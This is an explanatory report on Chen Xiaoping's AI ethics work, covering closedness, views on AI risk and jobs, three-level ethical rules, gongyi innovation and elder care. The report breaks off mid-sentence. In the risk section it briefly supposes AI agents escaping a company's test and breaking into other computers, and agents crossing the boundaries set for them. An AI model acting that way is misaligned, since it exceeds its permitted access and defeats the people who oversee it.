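# Chen Xiaoping on AI Ethics and Governance: Talks, Interviews and Arguments

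## Who Chen Xiaoping is and where the views were stated

Chen Xiaoping (陈小平) is a Chinese roboticist and a professor of computer science at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. Chen heads the university's robotics laboratory, which built the household service robot KeJia (可佳) and the humanlike robot Jia Jia (佳佳). In 2018 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) asked Chen to set up a committee on AI ethics. The interviews, talks and papers that followed discuss which common fears about AI deserve attention, where people can rely on existing AI, what AI ethics should achieve, and how people relate to machines that look and talk like them.

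Two of Chen's terms recur throughout. Closedness (封闭性), the condition Chen sets for applying existing AI, means that the setting is bounded in a sense the papers define formally. Gongyi innovation (公义创新) is innovation that pursues social as well as economic benefit. Chen came to ethics late, after a long career trying to make robots work, which explains a good deal about the arguments.

### The laboratory and its robots

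Chen was born in Beijing in October 1955 and studied at USTC and Anhui University, according to *陳小平*, an entry in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. USTC's staff profile, *陈小平*, lists Chen's main research subjects as the formal modelling of intelligent agents and the technology of systems in which several robots work together.

RoboCup, an international contest that began with robot football and later added trials of household robots, tests both. Chen's teams have won twelve world titles or first places there, by the university's count. Chen has also chaired the contest's China committee, served on the board of the international federation, and helped chair the world event in 2008 and 2015. Robot football requires difficult planning because each player must choose its next move without knowing what the others will do and with little chance to communicate with its teammates. A 2011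 paper by Chen with Feng Wu and Shlomo Zilberstein studies this problem in general form, as planning for several agents with limited communication.

KeJia was an attempt to build a robot that could work in a kitchen, which lacks the marked lines and fixed rules of a football pitch. The robot had to take a request in ordinary language, work out a sequence of actions and carry it out among objects its builders had never seen. Nobody can write down in advance everything such a robot will need to know, such as where a particular family keeps its cups or how a newly bought appliance works. Chen's answer was "open knowledge" (开放知识), meaning knowledge that comes from outside the robot's own program, such as plain-language descriptions of household tasks. The robot has to find the knowledge it lacks and turn it into a form its planning software can use. Four of the ten representative papers on Chen's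 profile concern this kind of knowledge gathering, and three of them have "open knowledge" in the title.

The profile pairs open knowledge with a second principle, 融差性, roughly "the capacity to accommodate discrepancies". Other papers on the list fit that description, covering soft robot arms driven by air through honeycomb-shaped chambers and a way to steer such arms without an exact model.

Years of this work are the most likely practical source of Chen's later caution about AI outside bounded settings, though this is an inference. A home is the standard example of an open setting, and researchers who send robots into homes learn early how much they failed to foresee. In *大模型的逻辑增强与人工智能驱动的行业创新*, Chen (2024) proposed using AI in factories by redesigning part of the industry until it was closed, including equipment and work processes if necessary. This is close to the opposite of what KeJia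 attempted.

The press nicknamed Jia Jia the "Robot Goddess". The robot raised questions about people more than about planning, and Chen drew on experiments with it when writing about emotion in 2020.

### From robots to ethics

Chen's call for ethical guidelines reached an international audience in January 2019 through the South China Morning Post article *China's top AI scientist drives development of ethical guidelines*. Chen argued that ethics research would be pointless for a technology far from use but valuable for those that might spread widely within ten or twenty years. Chen conceded that AI ethics did not yet receive much emphasis in China and hoped that discussion would change this.

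The European Union's expert group had published a first draft of its AI ethics guidelines in December 2018, so the newspaper presented China as catching up. Chinese interest in biomedical ethics had also surged after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited twins in late 2018. Chen welcomed the attention to ethics but resisted the comparison between AI and gene editing, arguing that the risks of AI lie mostly in its applications and not in the technology itself. Chen made the same distinction in most later writing.

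According to Hou's (侯, 2022) Japanese-language survey of Chinese research on AI ethics, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, China's State Council had already treated ethical norms as one of the safeguards of the national strategy in its AI development plan of July 2017, which used the word "ethics" about fifteen times.

Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019) reported on 10 January that the committee's members would first study particular sectors: data services, medicine, self-driving vehicles, smart manufacturing and robots for the care of old people. They would then publish the research and submit draft guidelines to policy-makers. Chen warned that the drafting would take quite a while. Chen told the South China Morning Post that care of the old was especially urgent, and that the committee included AI researchers, people from industry, and specialists in sociology and law.

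By June the plan had grown into an entire system of AI ethics, which Chen proposed in Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019), with guidelines on three levels and mechanisms to put them into effect. Chen also listed supporters: research leaders at Microsoft, the China Robot Industry Alliance, the Berggruen Research Center at Peking University, and Jinri Toutiao, a Chinese news app. The list is Chen's own account, and supporting a plan requires little commitment. The foreign interest is easier to verify because the people concerned spoke to Xinhua themselves. Wendell Wallach, an AI ethics specialist at Yale, looked forward to Chinese participation in an international congress on AI governance due to meet in April 2020. Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology, wanted more cooperation between China, Europe and the United States.

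### When the committee began, and what it has done

Sources differ on when the committee started. Xinhua dates Chen's appointment to 2018, and the South China Morning Post reports that the committee held its first conference that year. Hou gives the founding date as 26 May 2019, citing a notice about a forum on AI ethics. Yet a December 2019 magazine article, which Hou also cites, describes Chen as head of the committee "(筹)", a label Chinese organisations use for a body still in preparation.

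These dates probably belong to different steps. CAAI appointed Chen in 2018, and a group began to meet. The committee launched publicly in May 2019, the same month that CAAI's Li Deyi spoke of great expectations for it at the Global AI Technology Conference in Nanjing. It was then formally established some time after December. No single document gives this full sequence, but it is consistent with all of them.

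Other groups published their work sooner. On 17 June 2019, five days after the dateline of Chen's second Xinhua interview, a national expert committee on AI governance published eight principles for responsible AI, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and agile governance. The internet company Tencent published a report on technology ethics in July, and a group of young computer scientists issued a declaration in Shanghai in August. Hou's survey, which covers events up to January 2021, lists all three. Hou could not confirm any concrete output from CAAI's committee, but expected it to become an important centre for the field.

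What the committee demonstrably did was bring people together. With the Berggruen Research Center it ran an annual forum on AI ethics "from a global perspective", and Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* describes the third, in Hangzhou on 6 June. The year must be 2021, to judge by the count from 2019 and by speakers who treated 2020 as complete. One panel dealt with putting ethics into practice and another with AI and human society. The range of speakers was wide:

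- Yao Xin, a computer scientist, explained how a learning system might balance accuracy against several measures of fairness that conflict with one another.
- Xu Ke, a legal scholar, went through what the Personal Information Protection Law meant for profiling, personalised recommendations and automated decisions.
- Cao Jianfeng of Tencent's research institute compared the ethics committees of large technology companies.
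- Zhu Jing, a philosopher, spoke on human nature.

Yao told the audience that governments, universities and companies had issued 101 guiding documents on AI between 2010 and 2020, and that 86 of them listed transparency as a keyword. The number of documents may help to explain why the committee changed direction. A Chinese set of guidelines would have filled a gap in January 2019, but two years later there were already more than enough principles, and the forum opened with the question of how to apply the ones that people already accepted.

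Chen was still director of CAAI's working committee on AI ethics and governance (人工智能伦理与治理工委会) in December 2024, according to the author's note to Chen's paper of that month. Baidu Baike uses an older name for the committee that mentions only ethics and morality. The note is the latest dated evidence of Chen's leadership, so who holds the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed. It also lists Chen as chief AI scientist at the Guangdong Academy of Sciences and records a research grant for human-robot cooperation in aircraft manufacturing. Chen therefore develops industrial AI as well as writing about its governance, which helps in judging what the technology can do but also gives Chen a stake in its adoption.

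### The main statements in order

Chen's views appear in newspapers, a trade magazine, philosophy and engineering journals, and a textbook. The bibliographies in Hou's survey and Chen's 2024 paper give dates for many of these publications. Most of the other dates come from *专家推荐*, a reading list on USTC's AI ethics site, and *2025年论文发表* (2025), the USTC Robotics Lab's own record of its papers.

- June 2019: Chen told Xinhua what a system of AI ethics should contain and what its mission should be.
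- December 2019: In 金融电子化, a magazine on computing in finance, Chen offered a "panoramic, dynamic view" of AI ethics and answered three fears, namely loss of control of the technology, misuse of the technology, and loss of control of applications.
- Early 2020: A paper in the engineering journal 智能系统学报 introduced closedness and strong closedness, and used them to mark the limits, conditions of use and ethical risks of existing AI.
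- July 2020: Chen discussed AI and emotion, including the experiments with Jia Jia, in an article by Hu Minqi for China Science Daily (中国科学报).
- September 2020: In 哲学研究, a philosophy journal, Chen set out the goals, tasks and path of AI ethics under six topics.
- 2021: A paper in 科学与社会 ("Science and Society") joined the technical conditions of AI to an analysis of its risks and a case for a new model of innovation.
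- June 2021: Chen's talk at the Hangzhou forum asked whether AI can bring about the changes that humanity needs.
- 2021: An interview in issue 46 of the review 信睿周报 presented gongyi innovation as the model of innovation for the age of AI.
- 2021: USTC's press published Chen's textbook 人工智能伦理导引 ("An Introduction to AI Ethics").
- 2023: Chen turned to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a formal theory in 智能系统学报 of how they predict the next piece of text.
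- 2024: An article in CAAI's own newsletter carried that work from basic research to the challenges of governance.
- December 2024: A paper in 技术经济 ("Journal of Technology Economics") explained the logical failures of large language models and proposed a way for manufacturers to use them all the same.
- 2025: In the third issue of the year of 探索与争鸣, a journal of ideas, Chen proposed three principles of AI as a route to the harmonious coexistence of machine intelligence and human well-being.

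The 2019 newspaper interviews, in English, and the December 2024 paper, in Chinese, give Chen's own words. This report relies on Hou's Japanese summary for the December 2019 magazine article and the July 2020 interview on emotion, and on the Berggruen Institute's English report for the Hangzhou talk. Using these secondhand accounts mainly affects vocabulary. For instance, the Berggruen report translates gongyi innovation as innovation "for the sake of public justice", which sounds more legal than Chen's definition.

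The dates also matter because Chen's focus shifted within nine months from how to organise ethics research to how the economy decides which technologies to build. In December 2019 Chen wanted separate departments for technical and ethical research, with the ethics department writing and improving the rules that the technical department would follow. Hou notes that this proposal is missing from the philosophy paper of September 2020, which emphasises replacing innovation for profit alone with gongyi innovation.

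## Which AI risks are real, and when AI can be relied on

In a December 2019 article in 金融电子化, Chen responds to three fears: that AI will rule humans, that immature AI products will harm their users, and that AI will take jobs faster than people can find new ones. According to Hou's summary, Chen regards AI rule as remote, harm to users as real but temporary, and job loss as part of a change that is now unavoidable. A few weeks later, Chen published a separate argument about closedness, which explains why Chen trusts AI in some settings and is wary of it in others.

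### The fear that AI will rule humans

Chen did not expect people to lose control of AI in the near term, because AI specialists had not predicted it and no firm evidence showed that it must happen. Chen accepted that people have to face the risk in the long run, but held that because the future is uncertain, they need objective scientific research more than conjecture.

Several of the Chinese warnings in Hou's survey did come from philosophers. Zhao Tingyang, for instance, argued in 2018 that an AI able to invent languages and reflect on its whole system would be like a god, and proposed building a self-destruct program into AI. But the premise about specialists no longer held by 2021, when Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues, including the computer scientists Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, published *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*. The paper warned that humanity might face major safety risks once AI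 reached the human level in all respects. It traced the danger to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that nobody can control.

Dong (2025) reports in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. A public statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at everything, followed that October. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* that the statement had more than 130,000 signatures by February 2026.

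Chen's other premise has held up better, because there is still no proof that AI must come to rule humans. But this lack of proof supports much less than Chen concludes from it. Engineers plan for a dam's failure without proof that the dam must fail. Whether to plan for AI rule depends on how likely it is and how soon it could happen, and Chen's argument includes no estimate of either.

Dong offers a different reason for doubting the warnings. Dong argues that governments, companies and professions each define AI risk in ways that suit them, and that American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The argument supports Chen's distrust of conjecture, but it applies equally to people who offer reassurance, including Chen, a roboticist who develops AI for factories.

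Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also made a technical case for alarm in a China Daily interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng argues that people would not understand much of what a superintelligence thought or did, so they would have less control over it. Because of its abilities, even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic. The usual way of giving a model human values, training it on people's ratings of its answers, would probably stop working. Zeng adds that a superintelligence would be conscious, but the argument does not depend on this, because a very capable system with slightly wrong goals would do the same damage without being conscious.

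Chen's definition of loss of control also sets the threshold very high, at AI governing humanity. Suppose AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a company's test and broke into another company's computers. This would not count as loss of control under Chen's definition, because the agents would not be governing humanity.

The definition thus leaves out cases in which people temporarily lose control of some systems. These cases are easier to study than AI rule, so scientific research on the larger risk could begin with them.

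Wang Yanyu (2020) also called for such research, arguing in *人工智能风险研究* that AI risk should become a field of its own, but was more pessimistic than Chen. Wang expected existing governance to have great difficulty containing future risks, because ethical rules fail to constrain behavior, companies fail to regulate themselves, terrorists can use the technology, and no area of innovation is forbidden.

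### Harm to users, and whether slowing down would help

"Misuse of the technology" (技术误用) has a narrower meaning in Chen's article than in most English writing on AI. It covers breaches of privacy, safety or fairness that happen because a product is immature or lacks ethical checks. Deliberate abuse by criminals or hostile states does not clearly fit any of the three fears. According to Yang and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use as a separate category, alongside malfunction and systemic risk.

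Chen accepted that harm of this kind was already occurring. Chen attributed it to a lack of relevant rules and to scientists, companies and regulators not yet understanding the ethical problems well enough. Chen also argued from history that new industries usually begin with many problems, and that only further development of the technology and the industry removes them, so holding the industry back delays solving them.

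Chen (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a fuller diagnosis and traced widely discussed ethical problems, such as threats to privacy, to three causes:

- Codes of practice arrive late. A company can sell a product before anyone has agreed what it may do with its users' data.
- Traditional design has what Chen calls "ethical non-closedness". Engineers define a problem by function, cost and performance, and leave ethical factors outside it.
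- People predict long-term effects badly. A product may pass every test at its launch and still change how a society works ten years later.

There is strong evidence that rules lag behind the technology. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, still described defences for AI safety as exploratory and found that traditional management fits AI poorly. Yang and colleagues report that Europe's technical standards for high-risk systems did not appear on schedule, and that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start of its high-risk rules to the availability of standards.

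It is less clear that slowing the industry would only delay the remedy. If late rules cause the harm, a slower industry would give rule-makers time to catch up. Chen's conclusion also assumes that they learn what rules to write mainly by watching products in use. This is plausible for ordinary faults. Zeng, who wants to slow the development of superintelligence, agrees that developers can deal with private data leaks and disinformation through repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation while they keep upgrading their models.

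Zeng and Chen disagree about irreversible mistakes. People can learn from using a technology only if they survive its failures and can correct them, and Zeng fears a failure that can't be reversed. Chen's historical argument therefore applies fairly well to misuse of the technology, but it doesn't justify hurrying towards systems that might escape control.

*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, takes a position between general speed and general delay. It criticises calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation for treating AI as uniform, and recommends fitting the rules to differences in stage, ability and setting. Chen does something similar on the technical side with the concept of closedness, judging a system together with the place where people use it.

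### Jobs

Loss of control of applications is the fear that AI in general use will cause serious social harm. Chen's example is many people losing their jobs and being unable to find new ones quickly.

Chen replies that many firms depend on simple, mechanical work that goes against human nature and are running short of people to do it. Both this shortage and unemployment come from the relocation of industry and rising productivity. Companies therefore cannot avoid using AI.

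The argument is sound for jobs that nobody will take, because a robot that does them puts nobody out of work. It has little bearing on people who have a job and want to keep it. Even if automation is unavoidable, that doesn't determine how fast it comes or what happens to the people it displaces, and the harm depends on both.

Chen was thinking of Chinese factories. In a December 2024 paper, Chen cites a figure from China's industry ministry that 80 per cent of the country's manufacturing had not yet been deeply modernised, and argues for upgrading traditional factories instead of letting them move abroad. Chen adds that economies which have already lost most of their manufacturing have very different needs for AI. The labour shortage of 2019 is therefore weak evidence about offices, where language models do writing and analysis that many people want to do for a living.

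Government policy, as well as economics, affects how quickly AI is adopted. In August 2025, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's report, China's State Council issued a policy called "AI+" to spread AI systematically through society. A government that can speed up adoption can also attach conditions to it, such as retraining. The June 2026 essay in 二十一世紀 still lists the shock to employment among the public's main concerns about AI.

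Some of the worry is about more than income. According to Hou, Zhao feared that people who wanted to work would find nothing to do and that their lives would lose meaning. Chen's point about human nature partly answers this, since few people find meaning in repeating one movement all day. But the answer depends on a long-term prediction that better work will replace the bad work, and two years later Chen named weak prediction of long-term effects as a cause of ethical problems.

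### What closedness requires

Chen divides AI into two families. Brute-force methods (强力法) reason from explicit knowledge, usually a fairly small number of general rules that people have written. Training methods (训练法) use large amounts of data to adjust a neural network's parameters. Both families need a bounded setting, but for different reasons.

A reasoning system needs a complete description of its area of work, D. In the 2024 paper's formal statement of this requirement, engineers need a precise language, Σ, that describes D without any uncertainty, and a body of knowledge written in Σ. The description is complete only if, for every starting condition c and every goal g that Σ can express, this knowledge settles whether c ⊃ g holds, that is, whether g follows if c is true.

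A trained network needs enough data to represent every kind of case it will encounter. Chen argues that no amount of data can do this in an open setting, such as natural language, because new kinds of cases keep arising.

The 2020 paper pairs closedness with a stricter standard, strong closedness. Chen's 2021 paper concludes from closedness that existing AI does not get its remarkable abilities entirely by learning on its own, because people first have to find or make a setting in which learning can succeed. This may be the best technical support for Chen's calm about the risk of AI ruling humans, since it means AI's abilities depend partly on human design.

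### AlphaGo Zero and the household robot

Chen's favourite example of a setting that people made closed is AlphaGo Zero, the program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017. It learned Go without records of human games. A Go board has 361 points, so a player has at most 362 options, including passing. The rules are fixed and both players see everything, but one element, the opponent, is still open.

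The difficulty shows up in the standard formula for choosing an action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Q is the value of taking action a in situation s. R is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of a later situation s′, and γ reduces the weight of later situations. T is the probability that the action leads to s′, and the sum runs over all the situations that might follow. In Go, T depends on how the opponent will reply, which the program cannot fully know.

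AlphaGo Zero uses a different definition:

Q(s, a) = Σ V(s′) / N(s, a)

Here V(s′) is the estimated rate of winning from position s′, and N is the number of times the program has tried move a in its search. If it has tried a move four times and reached positions with estimated winning rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the move is worth their average, 0.6. The formula no longer contains the unknown probability T, and the program can get all the estimates it needs by playing against itself. In Chen's view, this change of definition made the game closed. The program went on to play far better than any human and overturned much of what people believed about Go.

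The example is persuasive, but Chen overstates one point in saying that the average winning rate does not depend on the opponent. The program learns its averages from games against itself, so a player with a very unusual style might reach positions that those games rarely covered. Some uncertainty may therefore remain in real games, even though the new formula removes it from the calculation.

No such trick works in a home, because nobody can describe in advance everything that a household robot such as KeJia will meet. If a guest moves a chair or a child leaves a toy on the stairs, the description is out of date. The robot also cannot play millions of rounds of housework against itself, because no short set of rules determines what happens next or who has won.

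Factories fall in between, because their owners can rebuild them. Chen's 2024 paper proposes to do so in seven steps:

1. Engineers choose a fairly independent part of an industry and close it. They define the precise language and, where necessary, change the equipment, the processes and the organisation of work.
2. They rewrite the knowledge of that field in the new language.
3. They train a specialised language model to turn users' requests into statements in that language.
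4. They build a brute-force reasoning program to decide whether the requested goal follows from the stated conditions.
5. They prove that the program reasons validly, if possible with existing tools for automatic proof.
6. They check its conclusions against representative data from the field.
7. In daily use, an engineer confirms that the model has restated each request correctly before the reasoning program runs.

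The language model makes no decisions in this scheme. Chen concedes one gap, in the last step, where both the model and the engineer can misread a request, so an error may enter before the reasoning starts. A second gap is in the sixth step, where representative data can show that the description fits the factory in the cases engineers have sampled but cannot prove that it always fits. The guarantee can therefore be no stronger than the original closing of the factory.

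### Language models outside bounded settings

General-purpose language models are the obvious challenge to this argument. They answer questions on any subject in natural language, which Chen considers open, and a great many people find them useful.

Chen's reply in the 2024 paper starts from how the models predict the next piece of text, which is based on how strongly it is associated with the text before it. Chen imagines a model trained on just two sentences, "I want to go online, please open the browser" and "I want to listen to songs, please open the speaker". Given "I want to listen to songs, please open", the model will always continue with "the speaker", because nothing else followed those words in its training text. It can do this without understanding what a speaker is. Chen argues that this method always produces an answer but cannot guarantee that the answer is true.

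Chen then sets three conditions for a system that has knowledge, writing Kp for "the system knows p", and describes a test in which a model failed each:

- Whatever the system knows is true (Kp ⊃ p). In August 2023 a model faced a statement with 27 negation signs in front of it and counted 28.
- The system knows what it knows (Kp ⊃ KKp), and so uses it. In February 2023 ChatGPT had to say how many toys at 6 yuan a child could buy with 21 yuan plus 15. It answered five, then correctly worked out that 36 divided by 6 is six, and left the first answer standing.
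- The system knows what it does not know (¬Kp ⊃ K¬Kp), and so stays silent. GPT-4 had to find groups of numbers in a list that added up to 37. Every number in the list was even, so no group could, but the model offered answers anyway.

Wording can also cause failures. In June 2024, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked a model how many crossings a farmer with two chickens needs if the boat holds one person and two animals. The correct answer is one, but the model output five. Chen attributes the error to the wording, which leaves out that a farmer is a person and a chicken is an animal. A formal system needs these facts in writing, even though people supply them without noticing.

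All these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Chen went further and argued that more data could not fix the weakness, because association and logical reasoning differ in kind. His argument has held up poorly as a forecast of what models would be able to do. By the end of 2026, language models were producing proofs of major open problems in mathematics, and computers had checked every step.

The philosopher Zhang Liying had already questioned such a sharp division in *大语言模型推理机制探索*. Zhang agrees that a model's reasoning is basically pattern matching, built up from the surface of language, while people also work down from rules and meanings. But Zhang still counts pattern matching as a kind of reasoning and sees no conflict between the two. Zhang's suggested improvements include rules from the logic of ordinary language and outside standards for judging a model's inferences.

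Closedness holds up better as a claim about guarantees. Chen calls a program reliable at a task only if it is always right, and notes that many industries need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more. A very capable model can still miss that standard. The computer-checked proofs partly fit Chen's account, because a formal proof language is a closed setting in which a brute-force program can catch every invalid step. But they also depart from it, because the model found the proof itself, whereas Chen's factory scheme would have let it only restate the problem.

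Success in an open setting therefore does not refute closedness, as long as nobody treats a good record as a guarantee. But defended this way, closedness does little to help people decide which risks are worth taking. People rely on doctors and drivers who sometimes make mistakes. Chen rejects this comparison and holds machines to the standards of computer science. Those standards are reasonable for aircraft parts but too strict for a first draft of a letter. Chen allows for such cases, accepting in the same paper that reliability matters little in casual conversation.

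AI agents raise a harder problem because they take actions as well as answer questions. In Chen's account, people draw the boundary of a setting and machines work inside it, but an agent that can run programs and use networks might cross that boundary itself. Chen's factory scheme would prevent this by giving the model no power to act, but companies deploy agents so that they can act. People therefore have to keep testing whether an agent's boundary holds, including against the agent itself.

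## What AI ethics is for, and who should pay for it

Closedness concerns where AI can work reliably. It doesn't determine what people should use AI for. Chen addresses that question in what he calls the basic mission of AI ethics.

### The basic mission

According to Hou's summary of the December 2019 magazine article, the mission is to give AI ethical support so that AI and human well-being advance together in harmony. This means promoting good uses as well as preventing bad ones. Chen returned to the theme in the 2025 paper on three principles of AI, 人工智能三原则.

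Chen had already told Xinhua in June 2019 that AI ethics should not only restrain what companies deploy but also direct the technology towards major social problems, such as an ageing population, outdated industry, unevenly distributed resources and unbalanced economic development. These problems harm people whether or not anyone builds AI, and an ethics committee that can only forbid things will not reduce them. If an old man lies on the floor all night after a fall because nobody made an affordable device to detect it, he has been harmed by the lack of a product, and forbidding other products would not have helped him.

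In Xinhua's English article, Chen speaks of "maximizing benefits", while Hou's summary gives the more modest aim of promoting good and preventing harm. If the aim were to maximise total benefit, a company could justify exposing the private lives of a few people as long as enough others gained. Hou's version makes preventing harm a separate requirement. It is probably closer to what Chen meant, since the Xinhua article is a paraphrase and also mentions reducing risks.

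The idea is now common in China. *放心与放大*, a 2026 report from Fudan University, also gives "AI for good" two sides, reassuring people and enlarging what they can do. The June 2026 essay *中國人工智能立法* argues that AI law should do more than guard against risk. Neither text is evidence of Chen's influence.

### Three levels of rules

Chen told Xinhua that ethical guidelines should work on three levels:

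1. The basic mission is at the top and stays the same for a long time.
2. Ethical rules come next, and the mission guides them.
3. Compulsory codes of practice are at the bottom. They apply the rules to particular uses of AI and include technical norms, product standards and industry regulation.

Elder care shows how this could work. In November 2025, China Daily described a service that had put emergency buttons, smartwatches, sleep monitors and surveillance systems in the homes of 200 older people and sent out health data in real time. Suppose a care robot does the same job with a camera and a microphone. Chen gave Xinhua only an outline of the three levels, so the details that follow are an illustration.

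At the top level, the robot has to improve its owner's life without taking away their privacy. This rules out both a robot that records everything and one so restricted that it fails to detect when the owner falls.

The middle level turns this aim into rules. The robot may collect only the data it needs to detect a fall, and its owner must consent to this and be able to withdraw that consent. Another rule must specify who can consent for an owner with dementia.

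At the bottom level, a product standard might require the robot to analyse each image on its own computer, delete the image within seconds and send out only an alert. A technical norm might specify how the alert is encrypted, and a regulation might forbid the manufacturer to sell care data to insurers.

The arrangement lets the details change while the purpose stays fixed. If a cheap radar sensor becomes as good as a camera at detecting falls, the product standard needs rewriting, but the rule above it, that the robot may collect only what it needs, stays the same. The robot no longer needs pictures, so it may not collect them.

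A mission this broad may not settle conflicts between benefit and harm. The manufacturer might want to keep a year of video to improve fall detection for every customer, while the owner's daughter objects that the video shows her mother undressing. Both can appeal to the mission, because it doesn't specify how to weigh safety against privacy.

One reply is that the mission was never meant to decide cases, which is the job of the lower levels. A better reply is that a two-sided mission changes what people do when benefit and harm conflict. In the bathroom, for example, a fall on the hard floor is dangerous and a camera is most intrusive. A committee concerned only with restraint could ban the camera and consider its work finished. Under Chen's mission, the danger of falling is still an ethical problem after the ban, so somebody has to look for another way to reduce it, such as a pressure mat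 or a radar sensor.

This reply works as long as a better design exists. When there is none, someone has to choose, and the three levels include no rule of priority. A legal proposal by Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, has the same difficulty. Wang finds that China's scattered AI rules lack a core purpose, which leads to both gaps and duplicate regulation. Wang proposes trustworthiness as the purpose that would reconcile efficiency, safety and innovation, but a manufacturer and a customer can disagree about what trust requires as easily as about well-being.

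### Research, application and demand

The December 2019 article also contained a plan for organising the work. Ethics specialists would draw up principles and detailed rules from the basic mission. Researchers would work within those rules, and companies would turn the results into products. Using these products would create new social demand, which would lead to more research. For example, a family whose robot detects falls might next want it to notice when someone misses their medicine.

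Something like this loop already operates in elderly care. In *Smart and Inclusive*, Ren describes Chinese trials of smart care that give researchers data and new questions and demands, so that research and application reinforce each other.

Inside the loop, Chen kept technical and ethical research in separate departments. The obvious advantage is that ethics researchers are independent of the engineers, who have a reason to write lenient rules for a product they want to finish.

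The disadvantage is that ethics specialists who work apart from the engineers may not hear of the bathroom camera until the design is complete. In his 2021 paper, Chen criticised traditional design for leaving ethical factors outside the engineer's problem, and a separate ethics department could make this worse. The reading list on USTC's AI ethics site includes several works on the opposite approach, value-sensitive design, which considers ethical values from the start. Jeroen van den Hoven, one of the foreign specialists who spoke to Xinhua in 2019, co-wrote one of them.

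The philosophy paper of September 2020 left out the separation and stressed gongyi innovation, which in Hou's summary can also accommodate different cultural traditions. Hou gives no reason for the change. One possible reason is the disadvantage just described. Another is that the loop depends on companies selling things, so a need can enter it only if someone will pay to meet it, however well the ethics department writes its rules.

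People can also fail to demand protection from harms that matter. Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and Zheng Yuhan (2025), in *公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析*, measured how sensitive the Chinese public is to different values in AI. The public was most sensitive to transparency, followed by fair algorithms, job security and clear responsibility, and showed little concern about information security. If this is right, a loop driven by demand could improve a fall alarm every year without ever making it more private. The Fudan report likewise argues that opaque systems and unbalanced algorithmic power will not disappear by themselves as the technology improves.

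### The argument for gongyi innovation

Chen criticises the theory of innovation associated with the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter. Peking University's School of Economics explains that, in this theory, a manager runs production in the established way, while an entrepreneur creates a new combination of labour, land and capital. The result may be a new product, production method, form of organisation, market or source of materials. A successful entrepreneur earns excess profit because the new way is more efficient. An invention therefore becomes an innovation by succeeding commercially.

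Chen argues in a 2021 paper that limits in this model are the deeper cause of many ethical risks and also keep AI from helping much with major social problems.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the second claim. Suppose a fall monitor costs 300 yuan a month to run and a retired farmer can afford 50. A firm that supplies the farmer loses 250 yuan a month. Suppose also that quicker help after falls saves the local health fund an average of 400 yuan a month per user. Society would be at least 100 yuan a month better off with the monitor, but the saving goes to the health fund rather than the firm, so no firm that depends on sales to farmers will build it.

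The claim about ethical risks rests on similar reasoning. Harm reduces a firm's profit only if customers leave, courts award damages or regulators impose fines. If the firm sells the farmer's health data and the farmer never finds out, the sale only adds to its profit. Chen had already traced many ethical problems to codes of practice that are introduced late. The profit motive helps explain why firms do not wait for them.

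Chen presents this diagnosis as new. Its application to AI ethics may be new, but economists have long studied costs and benefits that fall on people outside a sale, called externalities. Some economists also dispute the picture of innovation that Chen wants to replace. In *The Republic of Entrepreneurs*, Zou argues that Schumpeter's heroic entrepreneur gets too much credit and that innovation is mainly a civic process. If Zou is right, innovation has never depended on heroic, profit-seeking entrepreneurs as much as Chen's contrast implies, and gongyi innovation would extend something that already exists.

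Chen recognises that gongyi innovation needs a substitute for the profit that motivates firms. The 2021 paper discusses how to build a "dynamic mechanism" for it, meaning a source of motivation that would keep it going. One work it cites is Siobhan O'Mahony's Stanford thesis on community-managed software projects, which suggests that Chen saw open-source software as relevant. Programmers write valuable software without selling it, often to solve a problem of their own or to earn a reputation. A volunteer can write code at home at almost no cost, but a care robot also needs motors, repairs and someone to visit when it breaks down, and somebody would have to pay for these even if the software were open source.

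### Care of the elderly as the test case

Chen's 2021 paper ends its argument by proposing a solution to the plight of elderly care, to illustrate what gongyi innovation could achieve. The problem is large. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI opens new pathways in eldercare* (2026) reports that 323 million people in China, or 23 per cent of the population, are aged 60 or above.

There is good evidence that the market leaves much of this need unmet. Feng Runhuan and Xu Tongcan (2026), in *银发无界*, a company-funded Tsinghua University report, identify three pressures. China grew old before it grew rich, which left little time to build public protection and family savings. Care services and the ability to pay for them are unevenly spread between town and country. Supply does not match demand, so families provide much of the care themselves, and it never becomes something a firm could sell. This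 illustrates Chen's point about commercial innovation.

Firms are already making products for older people, though. Exhibitors at a Shanghai trade fair in June 2026 launched many AI care products, and the city government reports that older people's spending is shifting from basic needs towards quality and enjoyment. Small developers are also involved. *AI with a human touch* (He, 2026) describes a 27-year-old from Lanzhou who created an app that turns an older person's spoken plans into a schedule with reminders. An app like this is cheap to copy and can reach people with little money, but it can't provide physical care, such as helping someone out of bed. What firms build still depends on what customers can afford.

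The state is also already involved. Liang (2025), in *Smart tech able to help China age with dignity*, credits policy and market innovation together for more than 1,800 smart eldercare platforms across the country. China's system therefore doesn't rely solely on the profit-driven innovation that Chen criticises, and the practical question is who pays for the people it still doesn't reach.

Two recent proposals answer this more directly than the general idea of gongyi innovation does:

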